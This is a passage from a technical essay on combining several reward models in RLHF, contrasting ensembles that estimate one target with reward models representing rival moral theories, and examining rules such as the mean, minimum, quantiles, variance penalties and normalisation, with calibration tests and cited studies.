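In their example, one reply has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both replies have the same total raw Bradley-Terry score, because the second reply's very high score on one property makes up for its poor score on the other. The new rule ranks the first reply higher, since it has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, compared with 45% for the second.

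The independence assumption matters because the separate reward models contain no information about how the judgements are correlated. Without that assumption, the first reply's chance of being good on both properties could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9. The upper limit is the minimum of the two probabilities, and it applies when a labeller who approves of a reply on the harder property always approves of it on the other. Taking the minimum can therefore be a reasonable way to estimate the chance that a reply is good on both.

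This justification doesn't apply to moral theories. Suppose someone gives equal credence to two theories. Reply C has a 20% chance of being acceptable on one and a 99% chance on the other, while reply D has a 50% chance on each. The probability of being acceptable on both theories is 0.20 for C and 0.25 for D, so the "and" rule ranks D higher. But if exactly one of the theories is correct, the probability that a reply is acceptable on the correct theory is the average of its two chances, which is 0.595 for C and 0.5 for D. The "and" rule also ignores credences, so a theory with 1% credence counts as much as one with 99%.

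Wang and colleagues tested their rule with two requirements, helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each on Anthropic's data and used them to train a small version of PaLM 2. They counted a reply as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both. The new rule won more often than the best weighted sum of the raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and when choosing the best of up to 191 samples.

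Some of this improvement came from reducing overoptimisation, because the logarithm flattens out above the reference score and leaves little to gain from extreme scores. But the rule also won when the policy had moved only a short way from the original, where there was little overoptimisation to prevent. Wang and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the rule favouring responses that do well on both properties. They also defined a win as success on both properties. This definition suits the rule's purpose, but it means the test doesn't show whether the rule works for theories of which only one is correct.

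### What happens when one reward model learns from everyone

Developers often pool comparisons from different people, or from the same people applying different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, the standard the labeller applied or a lapse of attention.

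They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The information is extremely valuable to a minority of users. Mentioning the grant would benefit users more on average, but most comparisons favour leaving it out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

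Their theorem says exactly how a reward model combines the hidden contexts. For each response $y$, define

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{A}} P(y \succ y'),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and the probability averages over contexts. This is the Borda count, known from voting theory, up to a change of scale. With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda counts. With only two responses, that amounts to a majority vote.

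The same would happen if developers pooled comparisons based on different moral theories in proportion to their credence in each theory. In the earlier case, where MEC rejected massively harming animals for a slight human benefit, 51% of the pooled comparisons would favour taking the benefit, so the reward model would score it higher than forgoing it. The comparisons record only which option each theory prefers, so they leave out the size of the harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

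Pooling is much less harmful when the hidden context is only random error. If the errors are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every response, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. The Borda count also gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences to gain influence, a problem that doesn't arise with theories.

### What a low quantile responds to

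Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response, in order to reveal hidden context. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and the other assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. They tested both on HH-RLHF, in which half the comparisons reflect helpfulness and honesty and the other half reflect harmlessness. The models received no information about which standard applied to each comparison.

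They estimated how much of the variation in scores the response itself explained, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, the response explained 89% of the variation after training on only helpfulness data, 77% after training on only harmlessness data, and 53% after training on both. The lower figure for the combined data reflects the conflict between the two standards, even though the model was given no labels for them.

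They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get a harmful response despite a model's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
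| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking responses by their 0.01 quantile lowered the jailbreak rate substantially, with little or no loss of accuracy. This quantile is so low that either standard, helpfulness or harmlessness, can determine it. Suppose a response scores 3 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness. If the model learns the distribution of scores perfectly, the response's 0.01 quantile is −3 whether harmlessness accounts for half the training data or only 2%.

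So the quantile mainly reflects a conflict between two requirements. Anthropic wanted responses to be both helpful and harmless, and the half-and-half split comes from how it collected the data rather than from 50% credence in each standard. Careless labelling and disagreement among labellers also widen the distribution and so affect the quantile.

By design, the quantile doesn't respond to errors that come from having too little data. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the predicted distribution needn't narrow even with infinite data. The reverse is more dangerous for RLHF, because a reward model can predict a narrow distribution for an unfamiliar response and be completely wrong. Their experiment compared scores for existing responses and didn't train a language model against the quantile, so it doesn't show whether the quantile would prevent overoptimisation.

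### Why annotators disagree

People can also disagree without any conflict between moral principles. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets with several human judgements per pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes, and a disagreement could have more than one.

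| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The other four causes concern refusals. The most common was disagreement about which of two refusals was better, at 20% in MultiPref and 0% in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

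This undermines the usual treatment of disagreement as noise, but it doesn't support treating disagreement as moral uncertainty. An annotator who likes short answers doesn't necessarily think long ones are morally wrong. When a request is unclear, the best response may be to ask what the user meant, but no combining rule can select that response if neither candidate reply asks.

Developers also can't rely on an ensemble to detect disagreements among annotators. Reward models are commonly trained on the majority's choice, and Zhang and colleagues found that such models were about as decisive when annotators disagreed about a pair of replies as when they agreed. Five models trained on the same majority labels could therefore give similar scores to a reply that many people dislike.

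Models that predict a distribution of scores were better than ordinary Bradley-Terry models at detecting disagreement among annotators. The measure was how often a model rated a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one on which annotators agreed, so guessing would score 50%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 49%. The mean-and-variance method from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 55% and 57% on the two datasets, and the best new models scored 62% and 65%. The predicted spread therefore contains some information about human disagreement, but not enough to identify it reliably.

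### Moral theories as sensors

Few systems have members that are meant to represent moral theories. *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) describes one, called AMULED. It prompts GPT-4o-mini to judge the available actions from five ethical outlooks: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. For each outlook, GPT-4o-mini gives every action a degree of belief that it is the best one. AMULED combines these beliefs into a reward, which it uses to train small agents that move around a grid or drive a simulated car, rather than a language model.

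The combining rule comes from engineering, where several sensors may give conflicting evidence about a fault in one machine. It gives less weight to sources that conflict more with the others, then combines the beliefs with Dempster's rule. When every belief concerns a single action, Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs in each action and rescales the results to add up to 1. If five outlooks each put 0.6 on one action and 0.4 on another, the combined belief in the first action is 0.88.

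AMULED's rule is sensible for independent sensors, because each reading adds evidence about the same machine. It is hard to justify for moral theories, because a theory that disagrees with the other four may be the correct one, and five theories that each slightly favour an action don't add up to a strong case for it. The rule also does the opposite of moral risk aversion by taking weight from a dissenting theory.

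In the grid task, an agent had to reach some milk while calming crying babies and not waking sleeping ones. In the driving task, it had to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and rescue elderly people trapped in traffic. Dubey and colleagues compared their rule with a majority vote, the highest belief and the average. Their rule usually achieved the ethical goals best, except for limiting lane changes. But they had chosen those goals themselves, so the test measures how well each rule recovered one set of goals, which is how one would evaluate estimates of a single target.

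The outlooks also contained errors. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recognised that moving right would wake a baby, judged this wrong and recommended moving right anyway, even when another route was just as short. Changing the ethical outlook in the prompt wouldn't correct a mistake in spatial reasoning, so several outlooks could share it.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, came closer to having one learned scoring model per theory. They fine-tuned separate language models on datasets for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the results with a version of MEC that divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. They gave the theories equal credence, partly because a survey had found that similar proportions of philosophers supported each.

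The combination matched commonsense moral judgements 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the individual models. An ensemble would be expected to improve in this way if all its members were estimating commonsense morality. The result isn't evidence that MEC handles rival theories well, since a correct theory might conflict with common sense. The datasets were also only loosely based on the theories. For the utilitarian dataset, annotators considered the well-being of the person described, while utilitarianism counts the well-being of everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge this. They used their models to judge actions rather than to train another model.

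A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no system that trains one reward model per moral theory and combines their scores to train a language model. *MoralReason* (2025) trains a separate language model for each of three moral frameworks and doesn't combine them. Training on utilitarianism nearly eliminated the other two frameworks from the model's choices, while training on virtue ethics produced no improvement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model argues from one assigned framework at a time, but its reward depends on the quality of its arguments, not on whether the action is right under that framework.

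One obstacle may be that researchers don't usually represent every theory as a reward. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that they tend to build consequentialism into the reward and treat duties as constraints on what a system may do. To make a reward model for an absolute duty, a developer would have to express a prohibition as a finite score, and the duty doesn't determine what that score should be.

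## Four tests on which the two uses of a formula come apart

Suppose one developer trains an accurate reward model for each of three moral theories, and another trains the same ordinary reward model three times. Both could use the same formula to combine their three scores. Four changes show whether the formula suits them both: raising one score, adding training data, adding reward models, and searching harder for high-scoring replies.

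### Raising one score

Suppose one reply has scores of (1, 1, 1) and another has (1, 1, 4). The second reply's scores are all at least as high as the first's. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 2, so a variance penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers its overall score to 0. The first reply has no variance and keeps its score of 1, so it ranks higher.

Raising member $i$'s score by a small amount changes the penalised score by that amount times

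$$p_i\big(1 - 2\lambda (R_i - \mu)\big).$$

This is negative for any member more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. The score of 4 is 2 points above the mean, so its effective weight is −1, and raising it by 0.1 lowers the result by about 0.1. If the third score rises from 1, the result climbs to 1.125 when the score reaches 1.75, then falls, and drops below 1 once the score passes 2.5.

A rule is monotonic if raising a score never lowers the result. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposes this as an axiom for robots and shows how the variance rule breaks it. One controller has four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the second.

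*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) points out that penalising the standard deviation doesn't help. If four of five members agree and the fifth scores a reply higher, any penalty constant above 0.5 makes the combined score lower than if all five had agreed, however small the difference. Williams requires rules for combining scores to be monotonic in each score so that gradient-based training stays tractable, yet the variance penalty is one of the rules he tests.

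For repeated estimates, marking down (1, 1, 4) can still be correct. Suppose nine in ten replies are easy to score and the rest are hard. Scoring errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for easy replies and 2 for hard ones. True rewards are normally distributed in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. A reply with scores of (1, 1, 1) is almost certainly easy, and its expected true reward is 0.92. A reply with scores of (1, 1, 4) is almost certainly hard, so its average score of 2 is much less reliable, and its expected true reward is only 0.86.

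If hard replies are also one point worse on average, the expected true reward of (1, 1, 4) falls to 0.29. Coste and colleagues had this danger in mind when they argued that a variance penalty stops a policy from exploiting one faulty reward model. Their argument depends on the spread of the scores indicating how reliable they are. If every reply had a known error of 0.5, the expected true reward of (1, 1, 4) would be 1.85, and the penalty would pick the worse reply.

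None of this applies to accurate scores from three theories. The two scores of 1 are evidence against the 4 only if all three members measure the same thing, and a welfare theory's score isn't evidence about what a duty of honesty implies. Doubting the third theory isn't a reason to prefer the first reply either. With credence $p_3$ in that theory, the second reply has an expected choiceworthiness of $1 + 3p_3$, which is never below the first reply's 1. Even a person who rejected the theory completely would be indifferent between the two replies.

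The case for the second reply doesn't require intertheoretic comparisons, because it only involves comparing the replies on each theory's own scale. Theories have no claim to equal treatment, so the fact that (1, 1, 1) treats them equally is no reason to prefer it, though it might be if the members were people.

None of the other rules ranks the second reply lower. The mean gives it 2, the entropic rule with $\beta = 1$ gives it 1.38, and risk-weighted expected value with $r(p) = p^2$ gives it 1.33. The minimum, median, one-third quantile and 40% CVaR all give it 1, so they rank the two replies equally.

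One can also repair the variance penalty, using a method that *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) attributes to Maccheroni and colleagues. The method rules out negative weights, but with $\lambda = 1$ it gives both (1, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 4) a score of 1.125, so some improvements still don't raise the score.

### Adding training data

Better data removes disagreement among estimates but not among moral theories. As the dataset grows, a penalty chosen on a small dataset can therefore shift from guarding against reward-model error to expressing risk aversion across theories.

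In a simple model, each member has its own training data, and the variance of its error is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. At 1,000 comparisons, error contributes 4 to the variance among the members. For the theories, real differences add another 4.

| Comparisons per member | Variance among estimates | Penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Variance among theories | Penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
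|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4.04 | 2.02 |

The penalty shrinks along with the error when the formula is applied to estimates, but half of it remains when the formula is applied to theories. A developer who chose $\lambda$ when there were 1,000 comparisons, to guard against error, would end up with a penalty of about 2 that guards against almost no error. That penalty would be moral risk aversion, at a strength nobody had chosen on moral grounds.

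The model also suggests a practical check. If $v_n$ is the variance after training on $n$ comparisons and $v_{2n}$ the variance after training on twice as many, the part that more data won't remove is

$$2v_{2n} - v_n.$$

A fall from 8 to 6 implies a remainder of 4, while a fall from 8 to 4 implies none. Real errors won't follow the model exactly, so the estimate is rough. The estimate also misses any error that all the members share.

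The developer also has to measure both variances on the same replies. Coste and colleagues found that, even with correct labels, the variance almost tripled while a policy maximised the ensemble's mean. The policy had moved to replies on which the unchanged members disagreed more.

In their experiments, with a quarter of the labels wrong, ensembles still outperformed single reward models as the training set grew. They reported final gold scores rather than how disagreement changed with the amount of data, so these results don't test the prediction in the table.

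### Adding or copying a member

Suppose a reply's true reward is 0, and each member estimates it with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Adding a member makes the mean of the estimates more accurate but lowers their expected minimum.

| Members | Standard error of the mean | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | −1.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | −1.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −2.51 |
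| 500 | 0.04 | −3.04 |

With 100 members the developer knows the reward quite precisely, yet the minimum is further from it than with five. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, use an approximation for $N$ estimates with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_j R_j\big] \approx m - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N - \pi/8}{N - \pi/4 + 1}\right)\sigma.$$

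Taking the minimum therefore acts like subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and that multiple grows with the number of members.

This can be useful in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try an action to find out whether its value is overestimated. An and colleagues took the minimum over many learned estimates of an action's long-term value. They beat the previous best method on several simulated robot tasks simply by adding more estimates, although one task needed 500.

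Adding members increased the penalty on unfamiliar actions relative to familiar ones. For example, if the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for a familiar action and 2 for an unfamiliar one, taking the minimum penalises the unfamiliar action by 1.7 points more than the familiar one with five members, and by 3.8 points more with 100. A developer can therefore adjust the level of caution by changing the number of members and checking the results.

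The ensemble needed so many members partly because they were too similar. An and colleagues found that when a change in the action moved the members' estimates in the same direction, some unfamiliar actions produced little disagreement and escaped the penalty. Training the members to differ reduced the number required to as little as a tenth. Separate training data may not make members differ enough. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an ensemble whose members learned from separate parts of a dataset but still varied too little, so it underestimated the uncertainty.

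Exact copies of a member, the extreme case, add no information and leave the minimum unchanged, but they affect rules that weight members equally. Suppose reply A scores (6, 6, 6, 6, 1) and reply B scores 4 from every member. Adding two copies of the member that scored A at 1 lowers A's mean from 5 to 3.86, so B wins. Adding five copies of a member that scored A at 6 instead raises A's score under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ from 3 to 4.4, so A wins. When the scores are estimates, a good rule would give a group of copies the weight of one member.

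For theories, credences prevent this kind of distortion. Splitting a theory with 20% credence into two identical versions with 10% each leaves the mean, variance and CVaR unchanged. The minimum can change, however, if the versions differ. If a duty-based theory scores a reply at −3, and a more careful description yields two versions that score it at −2 and −4, the minimum falls to −4. The credence-weighted mean stays the same if the two versions have equal credence.

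Adding a theory can have a much larger effect. Suppose a sixth theory with 0.1% credence scores A at 0 and B at −1, and the other credences shrink slightly. The minimum, which previously favoured B by 4 to 1, now favours A by 0 to −1. The 40% CVaR hardly changes and still favours B, by 3.99 to 3.49.

This veto is the fanaticism that Szabo and colleagues proved the minimum has. A carelessly built sixth reward model would have the same veto in an ensemble of estimates, but its developer could compare it with labellers' judgements and remove it. A moral theory with a low credence, however, may be represented perfectly, so there may be no error to find.

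### Searching harder

Suppose one familiar reply has a true reward of 2, which the reward model scores without error. The other candidates are strange replies with true rewards of 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The developer subtracts from each reply's score a multiple of the standard deviation of its error. The last column shows how large this multiple must be to bring the highest score among the strange replies down to 2 on average.

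| Strange replies sampled | Average highest score | Multiple needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | None |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.51 |
| 12,500 | 3.9 | 1.9 |

The penalty should therefore increase with the amount of searching. *GEM* (2026) describes a method for choosing among candidate actions in offline reinforcement learning. The method subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation from each action's score, so that a larger set of candidates is less likely to produce a winner with a very uncertain score.

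This is the optimizer's curse again. A developer with correct posterior means wouldn't need to adjust anything, because every strange reply in the example has a posterior mean of 0 whether there are 10 or 12,500 of them.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n sampling can get worse once the number of samples passes a threshold. It also gives a limit for any method. If the replies worth finding make up 1% of the original model's output and the reward model's average squared error is 0.01, the worst-case loss is at least 0.25, however many samples the developer draws.

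The alternative algorithm accepts or rejects samples so as to limit how strongly it favours replies the original model rarely produces. If its setting is held fixed, drawing more samples eventually stops raising the learned score, and the guarantee on true quality doesn't get worse. On a set of grade-school maths problems, best-of-n sampling first became more accurate and then less accurate as it drew more samples, while the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy didn't decline. So pessimism that depends on how unusual a reply is can handle more samples without being retuned.

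Reinforcement learning also optimises against the scores. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that a summarisation policy trained on the mean score of a reward-model ensemble overoptimised significantly, and that an uncertainty penalty eliminated the problem. The penalty also lowered the learned score, possibly because it discouraged unfamiliar summaries whether they were good or bad. Given this drawback, a developer shouldn't use the strongest available penalty when optimisation is weak.

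Hahami and colleagues propose a default of $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$, which increases the variance penalty when the developer lets the policy move further by weakening the KL penalty. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.01 raises $\lambda$ from 2.5 to 50. An increase makes sense if the variance reflects error in the reward estimates, but its size is doubtful because Coste and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of only 0.1 when they tracked disagreement during reinforcement learning.

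When the theories are modelled accurately, even the direction is not justified. Suppose a search finds a reply with scores of (20, 20, 20, 20, −30) from five theories with equal credence. Its expected choiceworthiness is 10, and its risk-weighted value with $r(p) = p^3$ is −4.4. Someone with that risk function should prefer reply B, whose value is 4. That preference should be the same whether the developer found the extreme reply among 10 candidates or 12,500, because the search didn't change what any theory implies about it.

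A harder search may find such replies more often, so the choice of risk function may affect more decisions. That is a reason to choose the function carefully, but not to make it more risk-averse. If the theories' reward models contain errors, however, a harder search does call for more pessimism about each model's estimate of its own theory.

### The rules compared

In this table, L marks conclusions from the literature and D marks those derived from the examples above. The entries for theories assume accurate scores on a common scale.

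| Rule | Members estimate one target | Members are rival theories |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Reduces separate errors (L), but a single large overestimate can still raise it (L) | Passes all four tests (D), but a theory with enormous stakes can decide the choice (L) |
| Median | Limits the influence of one faulty member (L) | Ignores the stakes of every other theory once one has more than half the credence (L) |
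| One-third quantile | Copies of a member can change the result (D) | A theory with less than a third of the credence can't pull the result below every other theory's score (D) |
| 40% CVaR | Copies of a member can change the result (D) | Limits the effect of a new theory with a tiny credence and modest stakes (D), but can miss an improvement on one theory (D) |
| Minimum | Becomes more cautious as members are added (L) | Gives a veto to theories with tiny credences (L) |
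| Variance penalty | Can be right to mark down a lone high score (D), and fades as separate errors shrink (D) | Isn't monotonic (L), so it can reject a reply that is better on one theory and worse on none (D) |
| Entropic rule | Can reasonably become more cautious as the search gets harder (D) | Rewards any improvement on a theory with nonzero credence (D), but a harder search is no reason to change its constant (D) |
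| Risk-weighted value, $r(p) = p^2$ | Needs evidence that this function matches the errors (D) | Rewards any improvement on a theory with nonzero credence (D), but the function itself needs an ethical defence (L) |

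## What has to be calibrated in each case

When several reward models estimate the same target, calibration means matching their uncertainty estimates to their actual errors, using human judgements to check the match. There is no comparable record of errors for rival moral theories, so a developer who combines them has to choose a common scale, credences and an attitude to risk. Preference data can only partly settle these choices.

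### Testing a lower bound against preferences

A 95% lower bound is calibrated if the true reward lies above it 95% of the time. Nobody can observe the true reward, so developers have to test the preferences that the bounds predict. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward models' uncertainty, gives each score $R(y)$ a margin $c\,u(y)$. Here $u$ is typically the standard deviation across an ensemble, and $c$ sets the width. The lowest plausible probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ comes from comparing the low end of one interval with the high end of the other:

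$$\underline{p} = \sigma\Big(\big[R(y_1) - c\,u(y_1)\big] - \big[R(y_2) + c\,u(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

If the scores are 2 and 1 and both margins are 0.5, the predicted probability is 73% and its lower bound is 50%.

The test sorts held-out comparisons into bins with similar lower bounds. Suppose the average bound in a bin is 60%. If labellers preferred the first response in 70% of those comparisons, the bound holds, but if they preferred it in only 55%, the bound is 5 percentage points too high. The expected bound calibration error is the average of these excesses over the bins, with zero for any bin where the bound holds. Upper bounds need no separate test, because an upper bound on the preference for $y_1$ implies a lower bound on the preference for $y_2$.

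A reward model could pass the test by giving every response an enormous margin. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts the comparisons in which the two intervals don't overlap, and its ranking score rewards confident predictions that are right and penalises confident ones that are wrong. The test can also miss wrong bounds because it uses averages. In a bin where every bound is 60%, the true probability could be 90% for half the comparisons and 40% for the rest. The average is 65%, so the bin passes even though half of its bounds are wrong.

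The comparison covers four methods. The first trains several small neural networks on top of a frozen language model, and the second trains several low-rank adapters. The third takes a single model trained with DPO and randomly switches off parts of its final representation to produce a range of scores. The fourth computes a probability distribution over the weights of a single linear output layer. The models were trained on UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets, then tested on comparisons from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models.

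The linear layer scored highest in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The bound calibration error stayed below 0.01 with every method for the two language models whose calibration the paper examines most closely.

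### What held-out comparisons leave out

The calibration error can be below 0.01 even if the bounds are badly wrong for the replies that matter most, because the held-out test weights replies by how often they appear in the data, whereas the optimiser selects whichever reply scores highest. Suppose one comparison in 1,000 involves a strange reply that the reward models rate highly and labellers dislike. If the lower bound on the preference for it is 95% and labellers prefer it 5% of the time, these comparisons add less than 0.001 to the calibration error. Given enough samples, best-of-n sampling would still find and pick such a reply, as in the earlier example of rare, overrated replies.

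*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't show which bounds would still hold after it. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained policies and measured the chance that a trained policy scored worse than the original on a separate reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against the mean of 20 reward models, which averaged 58.6% accuracy on held-out comparisons. With the same reward models, and therefore the same held-out accuracy, the chance of a worse score was 28% under the tightest limit on how far the policy could move and 64% under the loosest.

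A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$, the constant Coste and colleagues had used in reinforcement learning, barely helped, and the chance still rose from 27% to 62%. Centring each score and dividing it by its variance kept the chance between 5% and 7%. The gains were smaller with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, where the same change lowered the chance from 38% to 25% under the loosest limit. The members' disagreement was therefore useful, but penalising it with a constant taken from another system gave little benefit.

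A developer can get more relevant evidence by collecting new labels on replies from the optimised policy and checking whether the bounds hold for them. The developer has to repeat this check as training continues, because the policy's replies keep changing.

### Offsets that look like disagreement

Part of the spread in a reward-model ensemble's scores may be unrelated to which reply is better. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on four parts of RewardBench. The models were separate output layers on one frozen language model, so they could easily make the same errors.

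| Test data | Mean variance of the preferred reply's score | Mean variance of the difference between the two replies' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

Each member tends to score both replies too high or too low by the same amount, because Bradley-Terry training leaves such offsets arbitrary. The offsets cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so the variance of the difference is much smaller than twice the variance of a single score, the value expected if errors on the two replies were independent and equally large. If the errors that remain after removing the offsets are independent and equally large, offsets account for about 72% of the variance of a single score on chat and 99% on reasoning.

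Constant offsets between reward models don't affect the ranking under the mean, but they distort cautious rules. If the offsets are larger than the real disagreements, the same model always has the lowest score, and the ensemble is no better than that model alone.

With a variance penalty, the effect of offsets between members depends on which member makes a mistake. Suppose three members agree about quality but have offsets of 3, 0 and −3, so that a reply with a true reward of 0 has a variance of 6. If the lowest member overrates a second such reply by 1, the scores are 3, 0 and −2, and the variance falls to 4.2. The penalty therefore favours the second reply, even though it is the one whose quality the members disagree about. Without the offsets, the same mistake would have raised the variance from 0 to 0.2.

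Intervals around individual scores can also be too wide for comparing replies. On reasoning, the standard deviation of a single score is about 2.2, so with $c = 1$ two replies' scores would have to be more than about 4.3 apart for their intervals not to overlap, but the standard deviation of the difference is only about 0.3. The bound calibration error wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't penalise bounds for being too cautious.

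A simple remedy is to subtract each member's score for a reference reply to the same prompt. *RewardUQ* instead adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero, a step it calls crucial but often overlooked.

### A common scale and a zero

Repeated reward models can safely have their offsets removed because they all have the same target. Changing one moral theory's zero or unit relative to another's, however, can amount to a substantive moral claim.

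Suppose a user asks about a friend's disappointing novel, and two accurate reward models, one for welfare and one for honesty, score a gentle reply and a frank one. Each pair of numbers gives the welfare score first and the honesty score second.

| Change to the honesty scores | Gentle reply | Frank reply | Minimum favours | MEC favours, with equal credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2 | 3, 5 | Frank, 3 to 2 | Frank, 4 to 3 |
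| Doubled | 4, 4 | 3, 10 | Gentle, 4 to 3 | Frank, 6.5 to 4 |
| Raised by 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 7 | Gentle, 4 to 3 | Frank, 5 to 4 |
| Divided by 4 | 4, 0.5 | 3, 1.25 | Frank, 1.25 to 0.5 | Gentle, 2.25 to 2.13 |

None of these changes affects how honesty ranks the two replies. Doubling honesty's scores widens the gap between the replies, yet surprisingly it reverses the choice under the minimum. Honesty's scores are no longer the lowest, so the welfare theory's scores now determine the choice.

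MEC also needs a common unit, as the last row shows. Only rules that compare levels across theories, such as the minimum and risk-weighted expected value, need a common zero as well, as in the example of Susan's two patients.

Refusing to answer may be neutral under a theory that only forbids lying, but a loss to the user under a welfare theory. Using refusal as the zero point for both theories assumes that it is equally good on both, which is itself an intertheoretic comparison.

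### Normalisation and its rivals

When two theories share a judgement, such as the wrongness of stealing, MacAskill and Ord use it as a common measure. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, look for methods that work without one. They first use MEC to combine any theories that are comparable, then apply proportional say, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers.

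One of their methods is variance voting, which builds on arguments by MacAskill and Cotton-Barratt for giving every theory's scores the same variance. Applied to replies, it ranks them by

$$f(x,y) = \sum_i p_i\, \frac{R_i(x,y) - \mu_i(x)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i(x)$ is theory $i$'s average score for the available replies to prompt $x$. To find $\sigma_i^2$, the method takes the variance of the theory's scores within each decision and averages it over the decisions the system faces. A theory can then have more influence on decisions where it has more at stake than usual.

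Normalising each decision separately would remove that influence. With two options, every theory's scores would become +1 and −1, and the option with more credence behind it would always win. In the earlier case of massively harming animals for a slight human benefit, the person would take the benefit, although MEC rejected it. Averaging over many decisions avoids this result, but still assumes that the stakes are equal overall under every theory. That is hard to accept when two theories differ only in whether they count animal suffering.

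Normalised scores also depend on which options are available. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problems, an agent can let a trolley hit several people or divert it towards one. Under utilitarianism, diverting the trolley scores −1 and doing nothing scores minus the number of people on the track. Under a duty-based theory, the scores are −1 and 0. With five people on the track and variances calculated from this decision alone, the agent diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than 50% credence.

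Neither theory would choose a doomsday option that scores −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on the duty-based theory, but adding one stretches the utilitarian scale so much that diversion then requires 89% credence. Giving every theory the same range from worst to best, another common proposal, would lower the threshold only to 88%. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same kind of shift towards doing nothing in reinforcement learning experiments with the doomsday option. The equivalent in RLHF would be a single terrible sample changing the choice between two ordinary replies.

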